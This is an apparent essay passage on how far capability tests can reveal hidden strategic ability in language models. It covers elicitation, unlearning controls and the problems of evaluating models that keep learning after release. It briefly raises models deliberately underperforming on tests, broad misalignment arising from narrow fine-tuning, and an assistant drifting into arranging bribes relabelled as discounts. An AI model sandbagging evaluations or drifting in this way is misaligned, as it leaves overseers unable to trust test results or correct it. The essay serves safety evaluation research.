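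These results support the part of the worry that concerns disposition, since they show that what people write about AI can influence what a model chooses when it plays an AI. But choosing between two written options doesn't show that a model could carry out the choice. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured propensity rather than execution, and that their models were too small for the long reasoning and tool use that a more realistic test would need.

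### What a test score can establish

When a model fails a test, it has shown only that it didn't succeed under those conditions. A different prompt, better tools or some further training might raise its score. If the testers try several methods m, the highest score is a lower bound on the model's ability:

$$\text{ability} \geq \max_m \text{score}(m)$$

The test with invented spouses shows how much results can depend on the method. The same models scored at chance when they answered immediately and did well when they reasoned in writing. Anyone who had tried only immediate answers would have concluded that the models couldn't combine the facts at all.

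Fine-tuning can reveal more than prompting, but it can also teach the model something new. One way to tell these apart is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained without the biology to models that had learned it in pretraining and were later trained to suppress it. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it didn't raise the scores of the models trained without the biology. The Wikipedia text therefore can't have taught the answers, so the suppressed knowledge must still have been in the weights.

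Tests of strategic ability have no comparable control, because researchers don't have an otherwise similar model that was never trained on text about strategy. If a model negotiated better after training on a thousand negotiations, it might have learned the skill from them. A large improvement after twenty examples would be better evidence that it already had most of the skill, but no agreed number of examples separates the two cases.

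The lower bound also holds only if the test measures what the testers intended. In the biology test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A negotiation test could have a similar flaw if the simulated supplier accepted almost any offer. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the assistant would do against a person.

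A low score would be even less informative if the model were deliberately underperforming. For these reasons, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. That evidence is stronger when several teams have tried hard to raise the score and failed.

### Whether broad training supplies goals and planning

Hidden strategic ability is a concern because several parts of it already exist separately. Models hold facts they don't state, make some inferences that nobody wrote down, and behave differently depending on what they have read about AI. OpenAI's results from October 2026 showed that they can also search for a solution for a long time, at least in mathematics. If a model could be as persistent in dealing with people, a test of single replies would miss most of what it could do.

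The opposing argument is that broad training alone gives a model neither a goal nor the ability to pursue one for long. A base model learns from the writing of people who want incompatible things, and it can continue a fraudster's email or an auditor's report, depending on the prompt. Tice and colleagues similarly describe pretraining as giving a model a range of behaviors that it draws on when told to act as a particular character. To guide a strategy, a goal would have to stay the same across many different prompts. Later training might produce such a goal.

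Sustained planning also requires more reliability than pretraining usually provides. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of completing n steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing every step is 36% for 20 steps and 8% for 50. With broad pretraining alone, the 8-billion-parameter model in the July 2026 comparison did not finish even three-step chains of Gmail tasks, so it lacked something other than breadth. Larger models do much better, but developers also train them heavily on long tasks.

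I find no support in these results for the idea that breadth alone produces a hidden strategist.

The worry is more plausible for models that developers have trained to pursue long tasks, because that training could add persistence to what the models have learned from broad data about how people bargain and deceive. To test such a model, researchers would have to give it long tasks involving other people or agents and make a serious effort to get its best performance. None of the experiments on hidden facts, scattered information or text about AI did this.

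### Testing a model that keeps learning

All these tests describe a model's weights on the day of the test, so the results may no longer apply if the weights change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay on learning after release, points out that developers shape a model's behavior in training and look for failures before release, and that both practices assume the weights will stay fixed.

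The main concern in the essay is that learning could change how a model classifies things. Suppose the wholesale firm's assistant refuses to arrange bribes. If it gradually learned from the firm's emails to class certain payments to buyers as "discounts", it might arrange them without abandoning its rule against bribery. The essay includes no experiment that shows this happening.

Some evidence suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in other ways as if they were living in the 19th century. Other models became misaligned in many areas after training on insecure code. An update that taught the assistant new refund rules could therefore change behavior unrelated to refunds,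 and a test of refunds alone wouldn't detect the change.

Developers can test each update before releasing it, as Cursor does with Composer, if everyone shares one set of weights and there is time for testing. Even with one shared set of weights, updating every five hours could produce about 1,750 versions a year, too many to investigate each at length. If 1,000 firms each had their own weights and updated them monthly, there would be 12,000 versions a year. Developers would have to rely mostly on quick automatic tests, which are the most likely to miss an ability that takes effort to bring out.

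Small changes can also add up. Suppose the assistant passes 90% of a 1,000-question safety test. If the results for two versions vary independently, a difference of less than about 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An assistant that got half a point worse every month would pass each monthly comparison with its previous version but be six points worse after a year. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal the decline after about six months.

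An assistant's notes can also change after a test. O'Brien and colleagues' results with filtered models showed how much a relevant passage in the prompt can add to a model's performance, so testing the model without its notes would miss what the notes add.

Testing before release is hardest when a model updates its weights while people are using it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design in which a memory module changes its own weights as it processes text. Such a system leaves no gap between learning something and using it in which developers could test it. According to the essay, developers will probably rely more on monitoring during use, limits on what learning can change, and investigation of failures. Developers could also test the learning process itself by giving copies of the system different kinds of experience and examining each copy afterwards.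 These tests would cover only the experiences developers thought to try, and users would expose the system to others.
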